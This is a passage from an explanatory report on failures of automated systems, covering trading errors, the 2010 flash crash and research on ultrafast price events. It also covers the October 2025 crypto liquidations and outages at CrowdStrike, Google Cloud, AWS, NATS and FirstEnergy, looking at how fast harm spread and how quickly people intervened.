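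At Goldman, the blocks caught the problem, but a person overrode them. Citigroup had warnings that a trader could override and limits that nobody could, and in 2022 only the limits worked. Two cases are too few to prove a rule, but both count against the idea that automatic controls are safer when a person can overrule them.

None of these cases clearly shows a control stopping an error before it did serious harm. But such successes rarely become public, so their absence here is weaker evidence against automatic controls than it seems.

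### What the cases have in common

| Case | Origin | Time to detect | Time to stop | Who or what stopped it | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinium, 2010 | Wrong configuration file | Seconds | Seconds; about 5 seconds in all | Unclear; the safety system did not function properly | About $1 million |
| Knight, 2012 | Old code on one server | Staff saw the position at the open | Most of 45 minutes | Knight, after a failed repair | More than $460 million |
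| Citigroup, 2021 | Bug that disabled controls | About 12 minutes (estimate) | Up to 18 minutes | The exchange noticed; IT staff cancelled the order | None reported |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Typing mistake hidden by a software fault | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | Automatic limits, then the trader | $48 million |
| NYSE, 2023 | Backup system left running | 39 minutes | Auctions skipped at once | Automatic pauses in 84 securities | Over $5.77 million in claims |

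The losses are not quite comparable. The NYSE figure is what the exchange paid its members, while the others are trading losses of the firms that made the errors. None includes fines.

If Infinium lost $1 million in five seconds, it was losing about $12 million a minute, slightly more than Knight. Knight's total loss was more than 400 times as large because its error lasted about 540 times as long. The two firms traded different things, and the Infinium figures are rough, but the comparison suggests that an error that loses money very quickly need not be ruinous if it ends soon.

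Detection was slow for different reasons. At Citigroup in 2021, the bug had disabled the alerts. At Citigroup in 2022 and at the exchange in 2023, people saw strange prices within minutes but looked for the explanation in the news or in a client's orders. The simple formula doesn't show that a firm can notice the harm straight away and still take a long time to recognize that its own system is causing it.

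These cases can't show that slower, more manual trading would have been safer. The PRA's notice includes one error in which people did more of the work. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million of a company's shares from another bank to Citigroup, which meant buying and selling the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were above its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two by hand, and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They were too late with the second order, and noticed only after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale.

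With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. Citigroup lost $2.7 million on one order, more than twice what Infinium lost on thousands of orders. The bank responded with more automation, programming its system to check each exchange's size limit and keep orders within it.

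## Flash crashes in reconstructions and price records

A flash crash is a very large price fall that happens and largely reverses within minutes or less. One can happen even when every program in the market does what its owner wanted, although people often cite flash crashes as proof that fast trading programs contain dangerous errors.

Suppose 50 firms each run a program that sells a certain stock if its price drops 2 percent within a minute. The rule is sensible for any one firm, and each program passes its tests. But if a large sale quickly pushes the price down 2 percent, all 50 programs sell at once. A programmer reading one program's code couldn't see this danger without knowing what the other 49 do, which trading firms keep secret.

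A flash crash can help show how fast harm spreads in an automated market and whether people can intervene. It is evidence about programming errors only if someone traces the crash to a fault, as investigators traced Knight's losses to a fault in its router.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, spent almost five months reconstructing what happened.

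Traders had been nervous all day because of the Greek debt crisis. By mid-afternoon, sellers were already having difficulty finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company was selling the contracts to protect itself against a further fall in the value of shares it owned.

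The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, it had made another sale at least as large, using manual trading and several programs that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

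Tying sales to volume is normally cautious because heavy trading usually means many buyers, but on 6 May it did not. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts, and by 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 more than they had sold. Such firms avoid holding positions for long, so they began selling too, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

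All this trading counted as volume. If the market trades 100,000 contracts in a minute, a program with this rule tries to sell 9,000 in the next minute. If high-frequency firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, the program tries to sell 18,000, even though no new buyers have entered the market.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. In those 13 minutes, traders selling for longer-term reasons, including the mutual fund company, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was about nine times what the high-frequency firms had been willing to hold. The price fell until other traders bought the rest.

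By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told a Senate committee that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second when several traders sold 1,100 contracts. At $50 a point, those contracts were worth about $58 million, and selling them moved the price of the whole index by more than 1 percent.

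At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had risen more than 40 points. The pause gave new buy orders time to arrive while nobody could sell, though five seconds was too short for a person to work out what was wrong.

The mutual fund company's program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in roughly six minutes, finishing at about 2:51. It therefore sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, so its sales alone can't explain the crash. The number of people and programs willing to buy rose at 2:45.

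This is good evidence that an automatic stop can work when a person would act too late. But it is only one case, and buyers might have returned at that price without the pause.

### Shares that sold for a penny

The pause did not stop the fall in individual shares. CME Group pointed out that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture were still falling after the futures turned upward. The SEC chairman told Congress that Procter & Gamble had dropped about 36 percent and that a stock worth about $40 had traded for a penny.

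Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. After a pause, staff had to judge whether the prices were real, whether their own data was faulty, and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades. Some firms kept trading, some offered to buy fewer shares at lower prices, and some withdrew completely.

Their absence left little except stub quotes, which were offers at absurd prices, such as a penny or $100,000. Market makers posted them because the rules required them to quote a price at all times, and nobody expected to trade at them. But a market order buys or sells at the best price available, so when the best price was a penny, the exchanges' computers sold the shares for a penny.

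The CFTC and SEC staff looked for technical faults and found delays in some of the exchanges' price data. They concluded that the delays were not a primary cause of the crash, although worries about bad data had led some firms to stop trading. People noticed the crash within seconds but could not tell whether it was a real fall in prices or an error. Citigroup's staff faced a similar problem in 2022 and at first guessed wrong.

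That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 percent away from those just before the crash. Someone who had sold a $40 share got it back if the price was $15, but not if it was $17. Procter & Gamble shares fell by much less than 60 percent, so those who sold them at the bottom kept their losses.

### The dispute over the cause

Chilton concluded from the staff's report that "there was no one culprit". The report still gave a central role to the mutual fund company's sale, which was controversial. The 75,000 contracts in the sale were only about 1.5 percent of the roughly 5.1 million E-mini contracts traded that day, and the program was designed to keep its trading to no more than 9 percent of the volume at any time.

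These percentages understate the sale's importance because high-frequency firms trade the same contract many times. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than 40 percent of the 80,000 that longer-term sellers sold on net before the low.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, sorts the 15,422 accounts that traded the E-mini that day by trading behavior. Only 16 belonged to high-frequency traders, but these handled 29 percent of the volume, down from 34 percent over the previous three days. The high-frequency traders did not start the crash, and they traded much as they had on the earlier days. They kept their holdings small and sold quickly when prices moved against them, so they competed with other sellers for the few remaining buyers and made the fall worse.

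In this account, the programs did harm by behaving normally, so it is not evidence of a malfunction. The account is also not fully independent of the official report, since three of the four researchers worked at the CFTC.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasised a broken connection between markets. Investors can buy the S&P 500 through the E-mini or through a fund that owns the shares. The two prices normally stay together because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Menkveld and Yueshen found evidence that this arbitrage broke down around the time of the crash, so buyers in one market no longer helped sellers in the other. In Perrow's theory, tight coupling is dangerous because it spreads failures, but here the trouble may have been partly due to the loss of a connection between markets.

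In April 2015, American prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. According to Encyclopedia.pub, they accused him of using spoofing programs to place thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but his plea didn't settle how much he had contributed to the crash. The authorities argued that his fake sell orders had helped create the imbalance between sellers and buyers. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the order data and judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They thought the data fitted the staff's explanation of a badly executed sale in a fragile market.

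By the CFTC's own account, Sarao switched his program off at about 2:40, five minutes before the low. The fake orders could still have discouraged buyers earlier in the day, so he may have made the market more fragile without setting off the crash. Either way, his program did what he wanted. The authorities took almost five years to charge him, which supports Wellman's worry that a program that cheats can be harder to catch than one that loses its owner money.

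None of these explanations depends on a coding fault. The closest thing to a programming error was the mutual fund company's decision to ignore the price. The company sold 9 percent of the volume, as it intended, but it presumably didn't mean to sell into a collapsing market. One could call this a faulty setting or just a bad decision, like the production target in Wiener's bottle factory. Whether or not it was an error, nobody stopped the program before it had sold everything.

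### Crashes that last less than a second

A reconstruction like this takes months, so researchers can do it for only a few crashes. They can instead use a computer to search price records for every sudden movement.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden falls and rises. They counted a fall if, in less than 1.5 seconds, the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and lost more than 0.8 percent. They applied the same conditions in reverse to rises, or spikes. They found the 18,520 events that Wellman mentioned in his talk, about 15 per trading day across all the stocks. Later researchers called them ultrafast extreme events.

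Johnson and colleagues chose the time limit with human reactions in mind. They wrote that in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a signal and respond, and that even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise her king is in checkmate. Two of the events they illustrated lasted 25 milliseconds each, which is too short for anyone to intervene.

Johnson and colleagues also claimed that the market behaves differently at these speeds. Over longer periods, the sizes of price movements follow a power law, meaning that each doubling in size makes a movement rarer by the same factor. Events that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern very well. As the researchers included shorter and shorter events, the fit broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They inferred that people influence prices at the longer durations and that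 only machines do at the shorter ones.

To explain this, they used a model in which each trader looks at the last few price movements and picks the strategy that has worked best recently. If traders remember *m* movements, the model has 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies, so there are 16 with a memory of three movements and 1,024 with a memory of nine. If 200 traders share 16 strategies, each strategy has about 12 users on average, who all buy or sell together. If they share 1,024 strategies, most have one user or none.

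A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so Johnson and colleagues assumed that it uses little information about the past. Fast traders would then crowd into a few strategies by accident. In their model, the typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders when strategies are crowded, but only roughly with the square root of that number when they aren't. Four times as many traders would therefore quadruple the swing in a crowded market and roughly double it in an uncrowded one.

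Like the 50 firms in the earlier example, the programs in this model crash the market without containing any errors. The model also shows how harm might grow as more firms automate. But Johnson and colleagues had no data on who was trading, so they inferred the all-machine phase from the timing and size of price movements. They acknowledged that other explanations might fit and that choosing between them could require knowing who the traders were.

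### One large order or many small ones

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, tested a simpler explanation, that a single large order causes the crash. They applied almost the same definition to 478 companies in the S&P 500 during 2007 and 2008 and found 5,529 events. A large sell order from one trader should cause most of the fall in a single step, because it uses up all the offers to buy at the best prices, whereas many fast programs selling together should push the price down in many small steps.

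In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, one step moved the price by at least 0.5 percent. In 40 percent of the crashes and 45 percent of the spikes, a single step met the full 0.8 percent threshold. Braun and colleagues concluded that large orders were the main cause of at least 60 percent of the events and that most events were not primarily due to high-frequency trading.

The first part of this conclusion is a little stronger than their results, because the 60 percent figure depends on the lower threshold. The second part needs more caution, because a large order could have come from a program or from a person, such as a trader who typed an extra zero, and the price pattern would be the same. The test is therefore evidence against a feedback loop between programs, but it doesn't show that programs were uninvolved. In about four out of ten events, no single step reached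 even 0.5 percent, so many events could still be the kind of crash that Johnson and colleagues described.

The data also gave trade times only to the nearest second, so Braun and colleagues had to space the trades within each second evenly. As a result, they could not reliably distinguish a crash that took 25 milliseconds from one that took 900.

Their other results suggest that the number of orders waiting to trade matters most. In 2008, Goldman Sachs shares had 124 of these events and Apple shares had nine. Goldman's list of waiting orders had many empty price levels, so a large order would move its price much further than Apple's. The events became far more common at the height of the financial crisis in September and October 2008. Banks and other financial companies had about ten times as many per company as makers of everyday consumer goods.

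In many of the events, the price did not bounce back, so they were not flash crashes in the usual sense. About a quarter had almost fully reversed after a single trade, which looks like an accident that other traders quickly corrected. But in about 30 percent, the price had recovered less than a fifth of the movement after dozens of trades. Some of those may have been ordinary price changes that happened very quickly.

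### Fast traders as buyers of last resort

High-frequency firms might stop a sudden fall in prices by buying, or worsen it by selling or withdrawing. To find out which they do, researchers need data that identify these firms.

*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard and colleagues, 2018) uses such data for 40 large American stocks in 2008 and 2009. It defines an extreme movement as a ten-second price change among the largest 0.1 percent. A normal trading day has 2,340 ten-second periods, so each stock has two or three extreme movements a day on average. These are much more common than the events Johnson and colleagues counted, and most are probably much milder.

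On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during these movements, buying when others were rushing to sell and selling when others were rushing to buy. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the movements. But when several stocks had extreme movements at the same time, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

This makes sense if each firm can afford only a limited loss. A firm can absorb a shock in one stock while it earns money on others, but it can't absorb shocks in 50 stocks at once. The average is therefore much less reassuring about days like 6 May 2010 than about ordinary days. Simultaneous events are also not especially rare. Braun and colleagues found more than one ultrafast event in about 9 percent of the seconds that had any, including one second on 10 December 2008 with eight crashes, all in energy shares.

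On most days, fast traders cushion sudden price falls by buying, which is a reason to keep them in the market. But everyone else may come to rely on these buyers, which is dangerous because they leave when trouble spreads.

### Whether the events have become rarer

Exchanges introduced new limits on sudden price movements after 2010, which might have made ultrafast events rarer. But programs have taken over almost all trading since 2007, and that might have made such events more common.

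Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted them in 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and another 100 in 2021, with 81 stocks in both groups. Guhr had also worked on the earlier study of 2007 and 2008, and the definitions are close enough to put the results side by side:

| Period | Stocks | Events | Events per stock per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
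| 2014 | 100 | 526 | 5.3 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,461 | 14.6 |

Much of the increase came from one day, 28 January 2021, when many investors who had bet against certain companies had to buy back those companies' shares at rising prices. American Airlines alone had 444 events that day. Without those events, the rate for 2021 would be about 10 per stock, still almost twice the rate for 2014.

The events have not disappeared, but these figures don't show that they became more common, because the samples are too different. The first period includes the worst of a financial crisis and covers many stocks that trade less than those in the later samples. The counts for 2014 and 2021 include trading before the market opens and after it closes, when few orders are waiting and prices jump easily. The later data also record times to the millisecond or better. In any case, two separate years can't establish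 a trend, particularly when one stock on one day can account for almost a third of a year's events.

Henrichs and colleagues found that the difference between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event, and that the largest jumps tended to follow relatively little trading. They suggested that many events may begin when traders cancel waiting orders and leave gaps, so that the next order moves the price a long way, but they did not rule out other causes. This can happen whether the traders are people or programs.

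The results from Henrichs and colleagues also weaken the case for large orders as the trigger. The biggest price jump often came after the event had started, so it may have made the event worse without causing it. But like Johnson and colleagues, they didn't know who had placed the orders. They base their claim that the mix of traders doesn't matter on similar patterns in different years. Fast programs could still affect how often the gaps appear, since they can cancel thousands of orders before a person cancels one.

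### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Share trading has closing times, official data and exchanges that can cancel trades. Cryptocurrency markets run all night, often with much more borrowed money. On 10 October 2025 they had one of their largest cascades of forced sales, in which each sale helped to trigger others.

Late that Friday afternoon in New York, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded above $120,000 earlier in the day, fell to about $105,000 within an hour, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. CoinGlass, which collects data from crypto exchanges, counted about $19 billion of forced closures, known as liquidations, across more than 1.6 million accounts within 24 hours.

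The $19 billion is the size of the liquidated positions, not the amount traders lost. Suppose a trader deposits $10,000 and borrows enough to hold $100,000 of bitcoin. A 10 percent fall in the price would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's program sells the bitcoin a little before that point to protect the lender. The liquidation counts as about $90,000, although the trader lost at most $10,000. The total may be too low, because some exchanges publish only a sample of their liquidations.

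The announcement explains why prices began to fall sharply, but not how far they fell. American shares had dropped less than 3 percent that day on earlier news of the same trade dispute. Borrowing made crypto traders more vulnerable. Suppose some traders have borrowed enough to lose their deposits after a 5 percent fall, and others after a 10 percent fall. A 5 percent fall forces the first group to sell, and their sales may push the price down far enough to force the second group to sell too.

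Automatic selling made this happen faster. A traditional broker might telephone a customer and give her until the next day to deposit more money, while a crypto exchange's program closes her position within seconds, when many other programs are doing the same and few people want to buy. The available data can't show how much of the fall each factor caused. Slower sales would have given buyers more time to arrive, but lenders could have lost more if prices had kept falling.

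These programs mostly did what their owners intended. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, had something closer to a programming error. It valued some customers' deposits using prices from its own market. One of the deposited currencies, USDe, is supposed to be worth a dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying near a dollar on some other markets. Binance's program valued customers' USDe at the lower price and so liquidated some of their positions.

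Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. It said the worst of the wider crash came about 15 minutes before these price gaps, so the flaw could not have caused it. Binance had an interest in this conclusion, but if its timing is right, a flawed choice of price data added to the damage of a crash that had started for other reasons. Much like the latent errors at Knight and Citigroup, the flaw did little harm while prices on Binance matched those elsewhere, but became expensive during a panic.

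### What a price chart can't distinguish

The price records strongly support one part of the argument about speed. Thousands of times, prices have fallen and recovered faster than a person could react. In such cases, a human supervisor can only repair the damage afterwards or change the rules for next time.

The shortest crashes are the hardest to interrupt, but most are small and usually do less damage than longer ones. The average crash in the 2007–2008 data was about 1.4 percent, so someone who sold a $100 share at the bottom lost $1.40, and the price often recovered soon afterward. The much more harmful crashes of May 2010 and October 2025 lasted for minutes, long enough for the harm to spread and for people to see that something was wrong. Knight's loss also built up over 45 minutes.

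The records provide very little evidence of how often programming errors occur, partly because the search rules miss the errors we know about. A search for steady price movements lasting less than 1.5 seconds would probably miss the changes caused by Knight's router, because they built up much more slowly. It would also miss Citigroup's mistaken sale, which pushed European shares down over several minutes. Citigroup's million duplicate orders in 2021 might not have caused any unusual price movement.

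The New York Stock Exchange's missed auctions in 2023 might show up in price records, since at least one company's share price swung wildly within milliseconds. But on a chart, that swing could look the same as one caused by an impatient investor's large sale. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know who sent the orders and what they meant to do, and to check the exchange's logs.

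## Software outages in services that others depend on

Unlike price charts, the accounts that operators publish after a large computer service fails can show how long an error lay hidden, how fast the failure spread, how soon somebody noticed it and how long repairs took. Operators write them for customers they want to keep, so they have some reason to play down their own mistakes. Official inquiries also examined an air traffic control failure in 2023 and a blackout in 2003.

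### New data and dormant code

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Its Windows program, called the sensor, runs partly in the core of the operating system. It loads early in startup so that it can catch hostile programs that do the same. To respond quickly to new kinds of attack, CrowdStrike describes them in small data files, which the sensor can use without a change to its code.

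CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of 19 July 2024 to a version of the sensor released that February. A definitions file listed 21 items of information that a new type of description could use, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every description that CrowdStrike tested or sent out, including those in its 12 automated test cases for the new type, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing item.

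On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a description that required a particular value in the 21st position. An automatic validator passed it because the validator was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 items. When the sensor tried to read the 21st item, which didn't exist, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, or about 109,000 a minute on average. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could receive a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. If half of the computers needed 15 minutes of work each, the repairs took more than a million hours. Ten days later, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

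Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in a similar way. Google Cloud rents out computing and storage, and before it acts on a request from a customer's software, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by its customer Ventrata, Google added a new quota check to this program on 29 May. It installed the code one region at a time, which is good practice, but the code never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy triggered it, and none existed at the time.

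At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with some fields accidentally left blank entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted and crashed again.

Google first blamed an "invalid automated quota update", according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. In its full report, Google added that the code from May could not handle blank fields and lacked a setting that would have let Google switch it on gradually. The outage required both the bad data and the weak code, which had caused no trouble in the two weeks before the data arrived.

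Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes, they had used the new check's off switch to disable it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In one larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they needed, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Customers had much less information. Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata, whose software handles online orders and payments, announced after 42 minutes that it was investigating a problem, and after an hour that an outage at Google was interfering with orders. By then Google had known the cause for 50 minutes. GitLab's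 *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the company's service, which programmers use to store and test code, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes.

Users of an automated service may therefore take much longer to find an error in it than its operators. Engineers at Google could see that one program was crashing, while engineers at a customer's firm saw only that orders were failing, which could have had many causes in their own software.

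A person asked to approve Google's new policy might have spotted the blank fields. CrowdStrike's file would have been harder to catch, because it was dangerous only in combination with a miscount made in another program five months earlier.

### Two automatic processes that undid each other's work

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. Programs find services on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into machines' numerical addresses. Late on 19 October 2025, one of AWS's databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable at its data centres in Northern Virginia because its address had disappeared from the DNS.

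According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of directory entries, which must change when machines fail or the company adds new ones. AWS considers automation crucial for updating them. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, working independently in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails.

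An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the plan in force, but it does so only once, before it starts. On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers in this timeline are invented:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confirms that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then runs into delays | Idle | 9 |
| 2 | Still delayed | Applies plan 50 | 50 |
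| 3 | Applies plan 10, relying on its earlier check | Starts deleting plans much older than 50 | 10 |
| 4 | Finished | Deletes plan 10 | None |

This is a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in the wrong order. Each Enactor worked as programmed, and a tester could have run either one alone for years without seeing a problem. Similarly, a programmer studying one firm's trading program can't see what it will do in a market full of similar programs.

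At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the deletion removed every address for the database's main entry point in the region. It also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying a new plan, so the automation couldn't correct the error. Engineers began investigating immediately and identified the directory as the source within 50 minutes. They needed another hour and 47 minutes to restore all the addresses, partly because some of their internal tools depended on the same database.

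Engineers had corrected the original error by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. More than four-fifths of it came after the correction.

The longest delays involved EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual computers. A management program has to check each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and AWS can't start new virtual computers on a server without a lease. The checks used DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. The program kept spending time on renewals that had timed out, so it completed very few.

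AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. the engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management program's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 all of the leases were back. But AWS now had a backlog of network settings to send to new virtual computers. Another automatic system tested some of these computers before their settings had arrived. They failed, so the system took them out of service. It put them back when a later test succeeded, then sometimes removed them again.

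Customers began to see connection errors from this at 5:30, but AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 6:52. The first fault had been obvious because nobody could connect to the database, but this one came and went and affected only some customers. At 9:36 the engineers ended the connection errors by switching off the automatic removal of machines that failed the tests, a safeguard that had been making things worse.

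A smaller failure on the same night shows why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AWS had designed its customer support site to ignore an account system if it stopped responding. The account system kept responding, but incorrectly, so the support site locked out legitimate customers, who couldn't open a support case for almost three hours.

### A safe stop that stranded passengers

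At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, the computers that process flight plans for British air traffic control received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Within about 20 seconds, both the main system and its backup had shut down.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains what happened in those 20 seconds. NATS, the company that manages most British airspace, uses the software to find where each flight enters and leaves that airspace. Pilots and planners describe a route as a series of named points. European computers had added points to this plan, and the software accepted an exit point only if it was also in the airline's original plan.

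The software rejected the first two candidates for this reason. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software calculated that the aircraft would leave Britain long before it arrived.

The programmers had designed the software to stop when it couldn't process a flight plan, rather than risk giving controllers wrong information. The main system therefore disconnected itself, and the backup took over. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so it disconnected itself too. The backup protected NATS against broken hardware, but not against an error in the software both systems shared.

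The error had been in the software since September 2018. In almost five years, the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without triggering it. If one plan in 15 million has the combination of features that triggers the error, a test on a million randomly chosen plans would have only about a 6 percent chance of including one. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, argued that they could not reasonably have found the problem before the system went into use.

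But finding the error didn't require luck, because NATS's design document had described how to handle duplicate codes, and the manufacturer's programmers had accidentally left that part out. The review panel thought the two companies should have tested whether the software did what the design required. Some latent errors that random tests would almost never find are fairly easy to find by checking the code against the specification.

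Staff knew at once that processing had stopped, because alerts reached them immediately. But they took almost six hours to restart it. NATS published a detailed timeline:

- At 8:59 the engineers on site tried to restart the software, without success.
- At 9:06 they called a more specialised engineer, who was at home because of the holiday. He tried to help remotely.
- At 10:12 they agreed that he had to come in to restart the hardware. He arrived at 11:47, after being stuck in traffic.
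- At 11:53 they contacted the company's leading expert on the system.
- At 12:39 the expert called the manufacturer.
- At 12:58 the manufacturer told NATS how to isolate the message that was causing the trouble.
- At 2:27 p.m. automatic processing resumed.

The restarts failed because the Los Angeles plan was still first in the queue. Every time the engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The log recorded that the software had stopped but did not clearly identify the plan. The manufacturer solved the problem within 20 minutes of getting the call, before anyone understood why the plan was harmful. The engineers had followed their procedures, which required them to try each level of support before going to the next.

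Meanwhile, NATS staff had to type in flight plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, while the automatic system handled about 800 in a busy hour. Controllers still had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed, so NATS had to restrict traffic. It limited flights to 360 an hour at 11 a.m. and to 30 an hour at 1 p.m.

The failure caused no safety incident, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers, by the Civil Aviation Authority's estimate. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and some did not get home until the end of the week. The authority's review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

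The formula for damage from a program that takes wrong actions doesn't apply here, because the software took none and the harm came from work that stopped. When a service has replaced most of its manual capacity with automation, even a safe shutdown can be very damaging.

NATS estimated that a manual backup able to match 80 percent of the automatic system's capacity would need about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months of the year and cost £10.75 million a year. Over seven to nine years, it would cost as much as the 2023 failure did. NATS also expected so much manual typing of data to introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a full manual backup was not worth having, which modestly favours automation.

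NATS argued that shutting down completely was the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one flight plan or many were faulty. The panel thought a better design would have set the problem plan aside and kept running. The panel is probably right about a single odd plan, but setting plans aside is also risky, because a controller could then encounter an aircraft they have no information about.

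### The alarms that went quiet

In all of these cases, somebody noticed the main failure fairly quickly, but in Ohio on 14 August 2003 the people in charge did not, which led to the largest blackout in North American history.

FirstEnergy, an electricity company, used a computer system to warn its operators when a power line disconnected or a voltage went out of range. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program then stalled while handling one event, and new information piled up behind it. GE, which made the system, later told a reporter that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at once. If so, this was a race condition, like the AWS failure 22 years later.

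The rest of the system kept collecting accurate data, and an operator who looked through enough screens could have found it. But the operators relied on alarms to know where to look, and an absence of alarms normally meant that all was well. The company had no separate warning that the alarm system had failed.

The failure spread through the computers first. At 2:41 the main server failed and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too. The IT staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server by 3:08. Their checks showed that all the expected programs were running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room whether they worked.

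At 2:32, a neighbouring power company telephoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly disconnected. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Similar calls followed. In Skitka's experiment, volunteers followed false instructions on a screen, while here the lack of an alarm led people to reject true information from a colleague. Both groups seem to have relied too much on the computer.

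Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. A control room operator didn't tell the technology staff that the alarms weren't working until 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm. They discussed a complete restart, the only fix, but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have temporarily left the operators with even less information. The failures began spreading across the grid at about 4:06 and soon reached eight states and Canada. The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003).

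The operators had enough time to act, but they did not know they needed to. The Task Force's engineers simulated the grid as it stood at 3:05 and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. It lost that margin when the first of the three lines went down, about an hour before the blackout began to spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area.

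This makes the blackout good evidence that automation can make an error harder to detect, with serious consequences. It is weak evidence about the effect of speed, because the slow part of the failure lasted long enough for people to intervene.

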